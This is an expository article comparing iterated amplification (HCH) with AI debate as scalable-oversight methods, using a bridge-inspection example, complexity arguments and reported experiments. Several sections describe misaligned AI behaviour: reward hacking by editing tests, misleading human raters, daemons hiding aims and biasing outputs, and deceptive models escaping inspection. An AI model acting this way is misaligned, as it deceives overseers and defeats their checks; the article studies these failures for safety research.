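# Amplification by Repeated Debate, Compared with Amplified Imitation

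## Amplification, imitation and over-optimized proxies

In AI safety research, amplification is any procedure that uses AI systems to help a limited overseer answer or judge questions beyond its unaided ability. The overseer is usually a person, and the help matters most during training, when someone has to judge a learning system's work. Researchers have proposed several such procedures. In one, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. In another, a model learns to copy a person who can consult the model. Both address scalable oversight, which *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) frames as the question of whether an overseer with bounded resources can still evaluate and steer a more capable system.

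### Work that one person cannot check

Machine-learning systems improve through feedback, which an algorithm can provide for some tasks. In Go, for example, a program can apply the rules to determine who won. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call this an algorithmic training signal in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. For other tasks, a person provides the signal by labelling an image or judging whether a car drove well. Tasks such as designing a transit system or setting economic policy are harder, because one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge it. Some of these tasks have results that can eventually be observed, such as economic growth, but a system that has to wait years for each result will learn little.

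*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human can contribute. A person can demonstrate how to pick up a block with a robot gripper. A person can't demonstrate a backflip in the body of an oddly jointed robot, but can see whether the robot did one. In harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be mistaken, and so may the reply to that criticism.

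Suppose a judge must decide whether an AI-written safety analysis of a bridge design contains a fatal error, meaning one that leaves the conclusion "this bridge will carry its load" without support. The analysis has 1,024 elementary steps, each small enough for the judge to check alone, such as a wind speed from a table, a multiplication, or a citation of the building code. At ten minutes a step, checking them all takes about 170 hours. Spot checks help little. If exactly one step is wrong and the judge checks 50 at random, the chance of picking the wrong step is just under 5 percent.

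The difficulty comes from the form of the claim as much as from its length. The bridge analysis holds only if every step holds, so a single error can invalidate it, and a few random checks could easily miss that error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more forgiving case, a claim that stands if a majority of published papers support it. Suppose an AI system asserts that two-thirds of the papers do, when there is no majority. Then at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must be wrong, and ten random checks among them will turn up a bad one about 94 percent of the time.

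The judge in this example lacks only time, but real overseers have other limits too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons why human supervision scales badly: an agent may act faster than a person can review, or it may work outside the reviewer's expertise. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that an AI's advantage probably lies less in computing power than in having learned facts about the world that humans have not. For example, one step of the bridge analysis might depend on how a certain alloy ages, which the model learned from thousands of test reports and the judge could not confirm by calculation.

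Some requirements never appear in the instructions. Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent doing a research project in quantitative social science. Nobody thinks to tell it not to compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper could easily miss that it had done so.

An overseer who copes today will fall behind if the system it oversees grows stronger and it does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites measurements on four oversight games, including debate, in which every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

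### Amplification and distillation

The extra strength can come from the AI systems themselves. Holland and colleagues use "amplification" broadly, describing debate and several rival methods as ways of using AI to amplify the signal from human judgment. Christiano and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a human expert working on a problem with several copies of the model being trained.

In the bridge example, the judge might split the analysis into eight chapters of 128 steps, give each chapter to a copy of the model, ask each copy whether it finds an error and where, and then use the eight replies to decide whether the design is safe. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarizes Christiano's scheme, compares a person with such helpers to a chief executive who gets far more done in a day by delegating. The comparison also suggests a weakness, because delegating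 takes skill. If chapter two assumes steel and chapter five assumes concrete, each may be faultless on its own, and the judge will miss the conflict unless they think to ask about it.

A judge with eight assistants is slow and uses a lot of resources. Distillation addresses this by training a single fast model to reproduce what a slower, amplified process produces. Here the model would see the bridge analysis and learn to immediately give the answer that the judge and the eight copies reached together. The judge can then use copies of this better model for the next, harder problem.

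The guest post takes its analogy from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network guesses good moves without looking ahead. In the amplification step, a search procedure looks ahead by running the network many times, which finds better moves than the network would alone. In the distillation step, training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search selected. The two steps repeat until training on the search's moves no longer improves the network.

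Unlike bridge inspection, Go has rules that decide who won, and these provide an external standard for checking the whole cycle. Christiano and colleagues stress that their method has no such standard. The way the human splits up questions and combines the replies implicitly defines a good answer, and the model has to learn that standard while it is learning to be competent.

Either half of the cycle can therefore go wrong on its own. The guest post gives two separate requirements. Amplification should not introduce aims that nobody intended, and distillation should neither introduce such aims nor lose something the human cares about.

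### Copying and maximizing

Distillation can use imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the model learns to copy demonstrations. For example, a developer might collect reports by experienced bridge inspectors and train the model to write what an inspector would have written. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error to maximize a score. It writes its own reports, the judge rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated reports more likely.

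An imitator mostly stays within the range of known human behaviour, which *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* counts as a large but incomplete reduction in risk. Imitation also limits ability, because a perfect copy of an inspector misses whatever the inspector misses. A system that maximizes a score does not have this limit. It may find methods of analysis that no engineer has thought of, but it may also earn a high rating by means that any engineer would refuse to use.

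Amplification offers a way around the ceiling on imitation, because a model that only copies an inspector with capable assistants can end up better than any inspector working alone. Amplification can use either imitation or reward maximization. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they suspect that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the assisted human and train the model to maximize it. Amplified imitation is the version that only copies. Its idealized limit is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", a tree of humans who can each ask further copies of the tree. Debate uses maximization, since it trains the debaters to win.

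### When a score stops tracking what people want

A proxy utility is the measurable score that a system optimizes in place of what people really want. For the report-writing model, the proxy is the judge's rating, while people want a bridge that stays up. Ratings correlate with sound bridges in ordinary cases, because inspectors know their trade and sloppy reports tend to look sloppy. Christiano and colleagues give the larger example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may correlate with long-term benefit to society. Yet a system that maximizes it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

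Goodharting happens in that last step, when somebody optimizes a proxy so hard, or so far from familiar cases, that it no longer matches what people want. The name comes from Goodhart's law, usually worded "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk of choosing an unsound report depends on the intensity of the search. Suppose that one in every 100,000 reports the model might write is unsound but fools this particular judge into giving it the top rating. If the model writes five reports and keeps the best-rated one, the chance that a fooling report is among them is about one in 20,000. If it writes a million, the chance is above 99.99 percent, even though the judge and the judge's standards are the same. Some proposals therefore limit optimization itself, for instance with a quantilizer, which samples at random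 from the best-scoring part of a trusted range of outputs instead of taking the single best.

A proxy can also become unreliable with hardly any search when it is applied to cases far from familiar ones. A judge who has inspected steel road bridges for thirty years can give meaningful ratings of them, but the same judge's rating of a footbridge made from an untried composite may mean very little. A proxy's scope is the range of situations in which people can still trust it.

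Goodharting already happens. Li and colleagues report that in slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering, where passing tests is the proxy for working code, AI systems often cheat, for example by editing the test cases so that they always pass. They also cite experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which some systems' cheating generalized to dishonest and harmful actions unrelated to programming. Human ratings have the same weakness. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) says it is well documented that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, can give the model an incentive to mislead its raters.

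Better scores would not remove every danger. A learned predictor could still develop a daemon, an unintended goal-directed process that could bias its outputs. For example, a developer might train a predictor to forecast the judge's rulings on bridge analyses. Training rewards only accurate forecasts, but it might happen to produce a process inside the predictor with its own aim, such as getting a particular design built. That process would forecast accurately as long as errors led to correction, then bias the forecast when that design came up.

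Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats Goodharting and daemons as separate problems. Goodharting concerns whether people would like a model that really pursued the objective they set for it, while daemons concern whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. Hubinger doubts that inspecting a model after training would catch one that was actively hiding its aims. He also acknowledges that researchers poorly understand which kinds of model training tends to find, so the problem may turn out to be rare. Training a model to imitate people doesn't rule out daemons, because an imitator is itself a learned predictor.

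### Three senses of "iterated"

Writers on these schemes use "iterated" for three kinds of repetition, and arguments about one often do not apply to another.

A single debate already repeats turns, which lengthen the transcript but don't change the debaters. In Irving and colleagues' design, two debaters alternate short statements up to a limit, and then the judge rules. In the bridge analysis, each exchange could halve the stretch in dispute. One debater commits to a result at the midpoint, and the other picks the half it claims contains the error. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 steps to one.

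A series of whole debates can also adjust how hard the debaters optimize. Debaters start under a strict limit on optimization and argue over whether to relax it slightly. If the judge rules in favour, the next debate takes place under the looser limit, and the debaters argue over whether to relax it again. This continues until a judge rules against going further. The underlying model can stay the same throughout.

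In retraining, by contrast, developers use the results of earlier debates to adjust the model so that winning moves become more likely, then run new debates with the adjusted model. Irving and colleagues propose to produce strong debaters this way, through self-play, the method behind the best Go programs. Amplified imitation has a similar training cycle, but its model learns from an assisted human's answers rather than from winning.

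Irving and colleagues note that repeating a zero-sum game leaves optimal play unchanged, so each debate can be treated as a separate game. Holding many debates therefore makes a difference only if people carry something over from one to the next, such as a looser limit, a retrained model or a better standard of judgment.

In amplification by repeated debate, AI debaters argue before a judge, with a limit on how hard they may optimize for the verdict. People use a series of these debates to decide when to relax the limit, to improve the standard of judgment, and to widen the range of arguments they can trust. In amplified imitation, a model learns to copy the answers of a human who can consult the model. In each later round, the human consults a better model, and the model is trained to copy the human's new answers.

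## Amplified imitation: training a model to copy a human who consults it

In amplified imitation, a human H answers questions with help from a model M. Amp(M) is the procedure in which H receives a question, asks M subquestions, reads the replies and writes an answer. Hubinger calls Amp the amplification operator because it turns one way of answering questions into another, usually better one. Developers train M to copy Amp(M), then repeat the step with the improved M. If M₀ is the untrained model and Mₙ is the model after n rounds, the goal of each round is Mₙ₊₁ = Amp(Mₙ).

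At first M's replies are useless, so Amp(M) is only as good as H alone, and M learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then leave those to M and answer slightly harder ones, which M learns to answer next. Christiano and colleagues describe M as chasing a moving target. That target, Amp(M), stays ahead of M as long as H working with several copies of M does better than a single copy. M can still improve even if the teamwork is so inefficient that ten copies directed by H do only 10 percent better than one.

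Training takes far more questions than one person could answer, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model, H′, that learns to predict what H does: which subquestion H asks next, and what H concludes from the replies. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers a sample of questions with M's help, and the software records every decision.
2. H′ learns from those records.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with M.
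4. M learns from the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

H′ has to keep learning throughout, because M's replies change as M improves and H reacts to them differently. In a variant that Hubinger mentions, M takes H's place for some of the questions, more often when it is confident.

M is trained only on the question and H's final answer, not on the consultation that produced the answer. Once trained, M may therefore reach its answers in a very different way from H, so H's subquestions don't show how M reasons.

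### HCH and the bridge analysis

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) defined the ideal that this training approaches. Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult a machine too, as can the Hugh which that machine imitates, and so on. HCH, the whole arrangement, is a fixed point of the amplification operator, a model M for which M = Amp(M), so further rounds would not change it. Hubinger notes that training would reach it only with infinite data, model size and time.

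Suppose the judge asks HCH whether the 1,024-step bridge analysis contains a fatal error. Without reading the analysis, the human at the top asks one subquestion about steps 1 to 512 and another about steps 513 to 1,024. Each subquestion goes to another human, who halves the range again. After ten halvings, 1,024 humans each have a single step to check. They send their answers back up, and each human above them reports an error if either half contains one.

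The tree has 2,047 people, 1,024 at the bottom and 1,023 above them. If each needs ten minutes, they work about 341 hours in total, twice as long as a judge checking every step alone. But nobody works for more than ten minutes, and if everyone on a level works at the same time, the answer is ready in under two hours.

Amplified imitation gets the same answer without needing 2,047 people. M first learns to judge single steps by copying H. H then answers questions about pairs of steps, consulting M on each half, and M learns to copy those answers too. After ten such rounds, M can do the full analysis, and H never combines more than two replies at a time.

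Yes-or-no replies would still not reveal the conflict between the steel chapter and the concrete chapter. To catch it, each human must also ask what each half assumes and pass the answers upward.

The bridge tree ends because every subquestion covers fewer steps than the question above it. For the same reason, it has only one fixed point. H answers the single-step questions without M, the two-step answers depend only on those, and so on up the tree. If H instead passed every question to M unchanged, every possible model would satisfy M = Amp(M). A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a worse case, in which an answer brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique when questions can form a cycle, and replied that designers would have to rule out the bad solutions themselves.

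It is hard to say how much such a tree could do. The same commenter asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each human has one day and can ask ten questions of the level below, for a total of about 1.1 billion days of human work. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version could "go from no calculus to general relativity", but acknowledged that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. The bridge analysis avoids this problem because its author already wrote it as separate steps. Hubinger says some hard problems might need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, in which case HCH would fail on them.

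### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five small computational tasks. A hand-written program took the place of the human, H, and split up the questions. M was a Transformer, the type of neural network also used in language models. Answering the questions by splitting alone would have been inefficient on all five tasks.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
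|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle? | Do half the repeats, then the other half, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Find the two values, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
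| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first point on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The researchers also trained a model directly on correct answers. M learned all five tasks with amplified imitation, at worst modestly more slowly than the directly trained model. Amplified imitation used about twice as much computation per question because it had to generate its own training answers. But it required far less outside help, with at most 24,000 calls to the program, compared with tens of millions of correct examples for direct training. Christiano and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for realistic tasks because splitting a question is easier than answering it unaided,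 but they also expect those tasks to require many more examples.

The problems started with eight elements, and their size increased towards 64 each time M could predict at least 85 percent of its training answers. M was always somewhat less accurate than Amp(M), which it was copying. Amp(M) was slightly less accurate on each new level of difficulty than M was on the level below, because one answer at the higher level needs several correct answers from the lower one. These losses stayed small enough for training to succeed, even though Amp(M) kept changing as M learned.

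When the program asked for a basic fact, such as where one shuffle sends an item, it immediately got the correct answer rather than M's guess. It also split every question correctly. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can break up interesting real-world tasks.

### Amplifying and distilling language models in 2026

Some recent work trains language models in the same two steps, but with no human in the amplified role. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model breaks a question into subquestions, which a second model uses as hints so that it is more likely to solve the question. The second model won't have hints when it is in use, so training also teaches it to produce such solutions from the question alone.

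*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) uses criticism in a similar way. A model that writes prompts for another AI system first works with written critiques and a store of its past successes, then learns to write equally good prompts without them. *SAGE-32B* (2026) calls its method "Distillation and Amplification", but the help comes from a larger model, DeepSeek, which provided worked examples of multi-step tasks. The smaller model also learns from critiques how to correct its own failed attempts.

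This work suggests that the distillation step is practical, since a model can learn to do in one pass what used to take several. It provides less evidence about amplified imitation as a whole, which is for tasks where developers have neither known answers nor a stronger model to learn from. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing* trains on questions with known answers, and *SAGE-32B* learns from a model that is already stronger.

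### Why copying might be safer than seeking approval

When distillation uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation, the ideal is what paulfchristiano calls max-HCH, a system that maximizes the evaluation of a human who can consult max-HCH. The safety case for imitation depends on comparing a perfectly trained imitation model with a perfectly trained reinforcement learning model.

Let L(M) measure how far a model M falls short of a training objective. The objective is aligned at its optimum if every M that minimizes L is at least trying to do what people want. Such a model can still make honest mistakes, such as misreading a table of wind speeds.

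Imitation has a known optimum. A model that copies Amp(M) perfectly in every round, on an ever wider range of questions, ends up as HCH. People can reason about HCH by asking what its members would do. Max-HCH is harder to reason about because every level contains a system searching for the highest-rated answer. It is also unknown what perfect play in debate would look like.

HCH consists only of humans, whom developers can choose and instruct. Hubinger hopes that all the optimization will then come from those humans and not, for example, from ideas that take over the tree merely because they spread well.

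The argument also needs these humans to be trustworthy as a group, which is its weakest premise. Human societies are made up entirely of humans too, and they often do things that no sensible person would have chosen. If a clever but false argument persuades one member of the tree, that member may pass it on. Designers could limit everyone to short messages, which leave less room for such an argument, but the members might then be able to handle a complex task only by each carrying out one tiny step of a program that none of them understands. Hubinger accepts that members of the tree might pursue a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, though he thinks designers can do something about it.

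Finally, the comparison assumes that a system can game human approval, which is plausible given how raters already behave. To prevent this, the human could write an answer first and then rate the model's answer by how closely it matches, which seems similar to imitation. A persuasive answer could still change the rating, because the human reads it before rating it.

The optimum matters, even though no real training run reaches it, because better training methods bring models closer to it. Progress in machine learning therefore makes Goodharting worse if the optimum is bad and eventually helps if it is good, although a model only partway to a good optimum can still be dangerous.

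### What the human may ask

The definition of HCH allows its members to maximize approval themselves. For example, a human at the top who wants a bridge report could ask the tree to go through a million possible reports, have a copy rate each one, and return the highest-rated one. Although every member is human, the tree has then carried out the search that imitation was supposed to avoid, and a report that fools the raters will probably win. Without limits on what the human may ask, amplified imitation belongs in the same class as approval-based training.

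The obvious remedy is to forbid HCH's members from searching through arbitrary text for the highest rating or running arbitrary programs. Defenders of imitation can say that these rules make HCH less capable but no less aligned. That defence is not enough on its own, because an HCH whose members may answer only simple arithmetic questions is perfectly safe but nearly useless. The claim that HCH is aligned is therefore meaningful only for an HCH that can do a given amount of work. paulfchristiano noted the same tension, writing that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests.

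Restrictions can also make the rival methods safer. For example, designers could require every move in a debate to be a direct quotation or a sentence from a fixed, human-written library. A fair comparison has to allow restrictions on each method.

The argument supports an advantage for imitation only on tasks that a tree can do without searching. Checking the bridge analysis is such a task, because each member either checks a step or combines two replies. Inventing a better bridge than any engineer has designed probably isn't, since somebody would have to generate many candidates and pick one. It might be sensible to use imitation wherever it is enough and approval elsewhere.

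### Imperfect copies

The argument so far concerns HCH, but real training produces only approximate copies of the human. If each of the 2,047 answers in the bridge tree has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one is wrong. Many of these mistakes would be false alarms, which the judge could look up and dismiss. A real flaw goes unreported only if at least one of the eleven copies between the faulty step and the top overlooks it, and the chance of that is about 1.1 percent.

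These figures are too optimistic because a single model gives all 2,047 answers, so if it doesn't understand how a certain alloy ages, no copy does. Critics of amplified imitation also argue that imperfect copies will fail catastrophically when they do enormous amounts of work. They think making the copies accurate enough would require AI so advanced that somebody else would already have built a dangerous system by an easier method.

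Hubinger defends copying only in combination with other safeguards. In one version of his proposal, Amp(M) inspects M for signs of deception each time the model that M is copying changes. Amp(M) uses adversarial tests and transparency tools, which help people see what happens inside a network. In another version, M is trained both to copy Amp(M) and to lower the risk of catastrophe as Amp(M) judges it. The inspectors might look for myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. It would have no reason to lie about an alloy to get a particular bridge built.

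This answers the objection only if the inspection works. Hubinger points out that the overseer is always at least as strong as the models that M learned from, but M may become stronger than those models by finding a more compact way to do their work. Even a stronger overseer might lack the tools to detect a deceptive model.

### Daemons and confidence thresholds

A daemon would be an especially bad kind of imperfect copy, because its errors would not be random. Training selects whatever process has best matched past answers, whether that is an honest model of the human or a daemon that copies the human for now. A learning method biased towards simple explanations may even favour the daemon, because a human brain takes a lot of information to describe, whereas a short program might specify a capable reasoner that can work out the rest.

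Amplification could also spread the damage. If a daemon reported that the one faulty step in the bridge tree was sound, the humans higher in the tree would combine the replies in good faith and approve the bridge. The next model would then be trained on their approval and learn to repeat the mistake.

Even an honest predictor can reproduce harmful influences from the world it predicts. If it is asked what a researcher will write after ten years of thought, it must account for the chance that a hostile AI will control the researcher's writing by then. There is much less time for that to happen if the researcher spends only ten minutes on each question, though a large tree contains a great many questions.

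One proposed defence is a confidence threshold, in which the system predicts the human's answer only when it is sure enough and otherwise asks the human. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) describes a similar imitator, which underestimates the probability of every action the human might take and uses the leftover probability to ask for help. One way to do this is to take the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the human assigns to each answer. Suppose three models assign "yes" probabilities of 98, 97 and 60 percent, and "no" probabilities of 2, 3 and 40 percent. The imitator then says "yes" 60 percent of the time, says "no" 2 percent of the time, and asks the human the other 38 percent of the time. If the third model is a daemon pushing for "no", it only makes the imitator ask the human more often. As long as one of the three models is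 honest, the imitator never gives an answer with a higher probability than that model assigns to it.

Cohen and Hutter prove a general result of this kind. If an event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting instead has an upper limit. Requests to the human also quickly become rare.

How rare depends on how probable the daemons are to begin with. In a simple case, the human always answers "yes" or "no" and each candidate model makes a definite prediction. Let ε be an upper bound on the daemons' total prior probability, and δ a lower bound on the correct model's. The system ignores any model whose prior probability is below δ and drops any model that makes a mistake. It answers "yes" only if the remaining models that predict "yes" outweigh those that predict "no" by more than ε, or if none predicts "no". The same rule holds for "no".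 A margin greater than ε means that "yes" would still win without the daemons' votes.

When the margin is too small, the system asks the human a question, and the answer eliminates roughly half of the remaining probability. With ε at one in 1,000, about ten questions bring the remaining probability down to 2ε. If δ is one in 100,000, at most 200 models then remain, and each further question removes at least one. The human therefore answers at most about 210 questions, or roughly log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ in general.

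The formula also shows that the method could fail if ε/δ is large. Researchers disagree about its size, and some take seriously the possibility that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The limit on requests would then be above 10³⁰, which is too high to be useful. The method also has to keep many models of the human running at once, while an ordinary neural network may be closer to a single model, so each answer could take many times as much computation. To keep the total risk of disaster fixed, each answer in a tree of 2,047 must be about 2,000 times safer than a single answer would have to be.

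Asking the human helps only if the system can safely wait for an answer. It can wait when the bridge is still being designed, but a system deciding whether to close a bridge in a storm may not have time to ask. Yes-or-no answers are also the easiest kind to predict, and candidate models can disagree about far more in a whole engineering report.

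## Debate as a way to strengthen a judge

Amplified imitation relies on people to split a question into parts. Debate leaves that work to two AI systems, which look for the weak point in each other's case and put it before the judge. Irving and colleagues define the game for two debaters, Alice and Bob:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
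3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Developers train the debaters by self-play, with copies of one model on both sides. Since people don't have time to judge every training debate, a second model learns to predict their verdicts and judges most of the debates. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

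Each debater chooses which answer to defend, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The hope is that each will choose the true answer because its opponent would expose a false one. This depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong. The debate should therefore stop only when it reaches its limit on statements or when a debater resigns because they have nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

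### Best play and the complexity analogy

For a yes-or-no question q, let Alice argue for yes and Bob for no. Call their statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and let H be the judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Alice picks her statements to make H as large as possible, and Bob picks his to make it as small as possible. With best play on both sides, the value of the debate is

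V(q) = max over x₀, min over x₁, max over x₂, … of H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

V(q) is 1 exactly when Alice has an opening statement she can defend against every reply. Debate gives the right answer if V(q) is 1 when the true answer to q is yes and 0 otherwise.

Irving and colleagues estimate how much this adds to the judge by replacing the human with a computer program. The program must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The range of questions it can settle grows with the number of turns:

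- With no debaters, the program works alone and can answer the questions in the class P.
- With Alice alone, it only has to check her evidence. This gives NP, the class of questions whose yes answers have a proof that is quick to check. One such question is whether a delivery route shorter than 1,000 kilometres passes through every town on a list.
- With one reply from Bob, the program can settle questions at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that starts with P and NP. For example, is there a bridge design within budget that no arrangement of traffic can overload? Alice names a design, Bob names an arrangement, and the program calculates the stresses.
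- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate reaches PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P or NP, though nobody has proved it.

Counting prime numbers shows how the judge can settle a question it could never work out alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Asked to split her count between the two halves, she says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that the second count is wrong and disputes it. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the second count again. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 times 5. For all the numbers of up to a hundred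 digits, the same debate takes about 330 splits. The judge has to check that the counts add up and test one number, while counting the primes directly would mean testing 10¹⁰⁰ numbers.

According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which best play in a polynomial-length debate solves the problem. Irving and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes a limited judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. It also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a human judge has fixed habits and gaps in knowledge. They present the result as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

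The mathematics predates the proposal. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces it to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on arguments between provers with unlimited computing power. A theorem cited in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that a single prover, without an opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE, provided the judge can ask randomly chosen questions. The case for a second debater is therefore that ordinary arguments, unlike the fully specified computations in these proofs, may need someone motivated to find the flaw.

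### One path through the bridge analysis

Suppose Alice says that the 1,024-step bridge analysis is sound, and Bob knows that step 617 is wrong. In each exchange, Alice commits to a result at the midpoint of the steps in dispute, and Bob disputes the half that contains step 617. After ten exchanges, only that step is left for the judge to check. If each exchange takes a minute to read and each step takes ten minutes to check, the judge finishes in 20 minutes, while checking every step would take about 170 hours.

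The tree of humans in HCH has to visit all 1,024 steps because the human at the top doesn't know where the error is. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described the debaters as having such a tree in their heads and taking one path down it. In debate, Bob still has to search the whole tree, but his computing time is much less scarce than the judge's attention.

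Finding step 617 wrong gives the judge stronger evidence about the analysis than finding it sound. If the step is wrong, the analysis is flawed, however good or bad the debaters are. If the step is sound, the judge has learned only that Bob's objection failed. To conclude that the other 1,023 steps are sound too, the judge has to assume that Bob would have found any error. Barnes makes the same point about transcripts in general. They are good evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser raised the relevant criticisms.

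Debate is a form of amplification because, under best play, the verdict on one step carries information about all 1,024. Training is supposed to bring the debaters close enough to best play, but it is uncertain whether it will. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

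Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how few bits the judge has to read. In the bridge example, the soundness of each step counts as one bit, which the judge reads by checking the step. Bob needs ten more bits to specify one step out of 1,024, so the judge reads eleven bits in all. No debate could work with fewer than ten, because a judge who reads nine bits, using the earlier ones to choose where to look next, has at most 511 possible places to look, and some steps would never affect the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same logarithmic growth holds for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. For an input of a million bits, they estimate that the judge reads around 20. These numbers again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and a person may need ten minutes to check a bit that a computer reads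 instantly.

### Wide trees and short debates

Bob could also have named step 617 in his first statement, because the bridge analysis is already written out. The debate needs ten exchanges only if the intermediate results are missing and Alice has to supply them.

In an online discussion of the 2018 paper, Geoffrey Irving said that an advantage of debate over amplified imitation is that debates can sometimes have a constant depth where an amplification tree needs a depth that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. This is because debate can work with trees that have very many branches at each point. Suppose the vacation question has 1,024 possible destinations and the judge can only compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if there is one, so Alice can win only by starting with the best. A tree of humans who each compare two destinations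 needs ten levels, like a knockout tournament.

The advantage is larger when the flaw lies in a combination of steps, like the conflict between the steel chapter and the concrete chapter. Any two of the 1,024 steps might conflict this way, and at ten minutes a pair, humans would need over 87,000 hours to compare all 523,776 pairs. Asking about assumptions is quicker, but somebody has to think of it. Bob can quote the two steps side by side. Irving similarly explains that a human may find it hard to ask the subquestion that reveals a flaw.

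A reply in the same discussion added that an error deep in an amplification tree may do no visible harm in training because the process never happens to visit that part of the tree. A debater that wins by exposing errors has a reason to look there.

Some questions can't be settled in a short debate. Irving and colleagues note that a dispute about the average of a large data set has to go through smaller and smaller subsets until one number is left, so its depth is logarithmic in the size of the data set even though the statistics are simple. They also acknowledge that debate's advantage over amplification disappears if developers train the system that asks subquestions so that it exposes inconsistencies, as a debater would.

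### Arguments that do not split cleanly

Both schemes depend on some version of factored cognition, the idea that sophisticated reasoning can consist of many small and mostly independent tasks. Some researchers are sceptical of this idea, but its defenders reply that anybody who thinks about a hard problem for long enough produces smaller problems. That is probably true, but a subproblem that makes sense to someone after a month's work may mean nothing to a judge who sees it for ten minutes. Debate has a weaker requirement than amplified imitation, which needs humans who can find a good way to split the question. Debate needs only debaters who can find one that the judge can follow.

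Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, whose premises both accept. The judge could check the logic without knowing what the words mean, just as an amateur can apply the rules of Go to a game between professionals. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this and leave open whether people can judge this way reliably.

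Much human reasoning isn't mechanical in this way. An engineer may distrust a design because of several weak signs, none decisive alone. Alice can summarize the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition. If they combine in a way the judge doesn't understand, a debater first has to convince the judge that the method of combining them is sound, which may be impossible.

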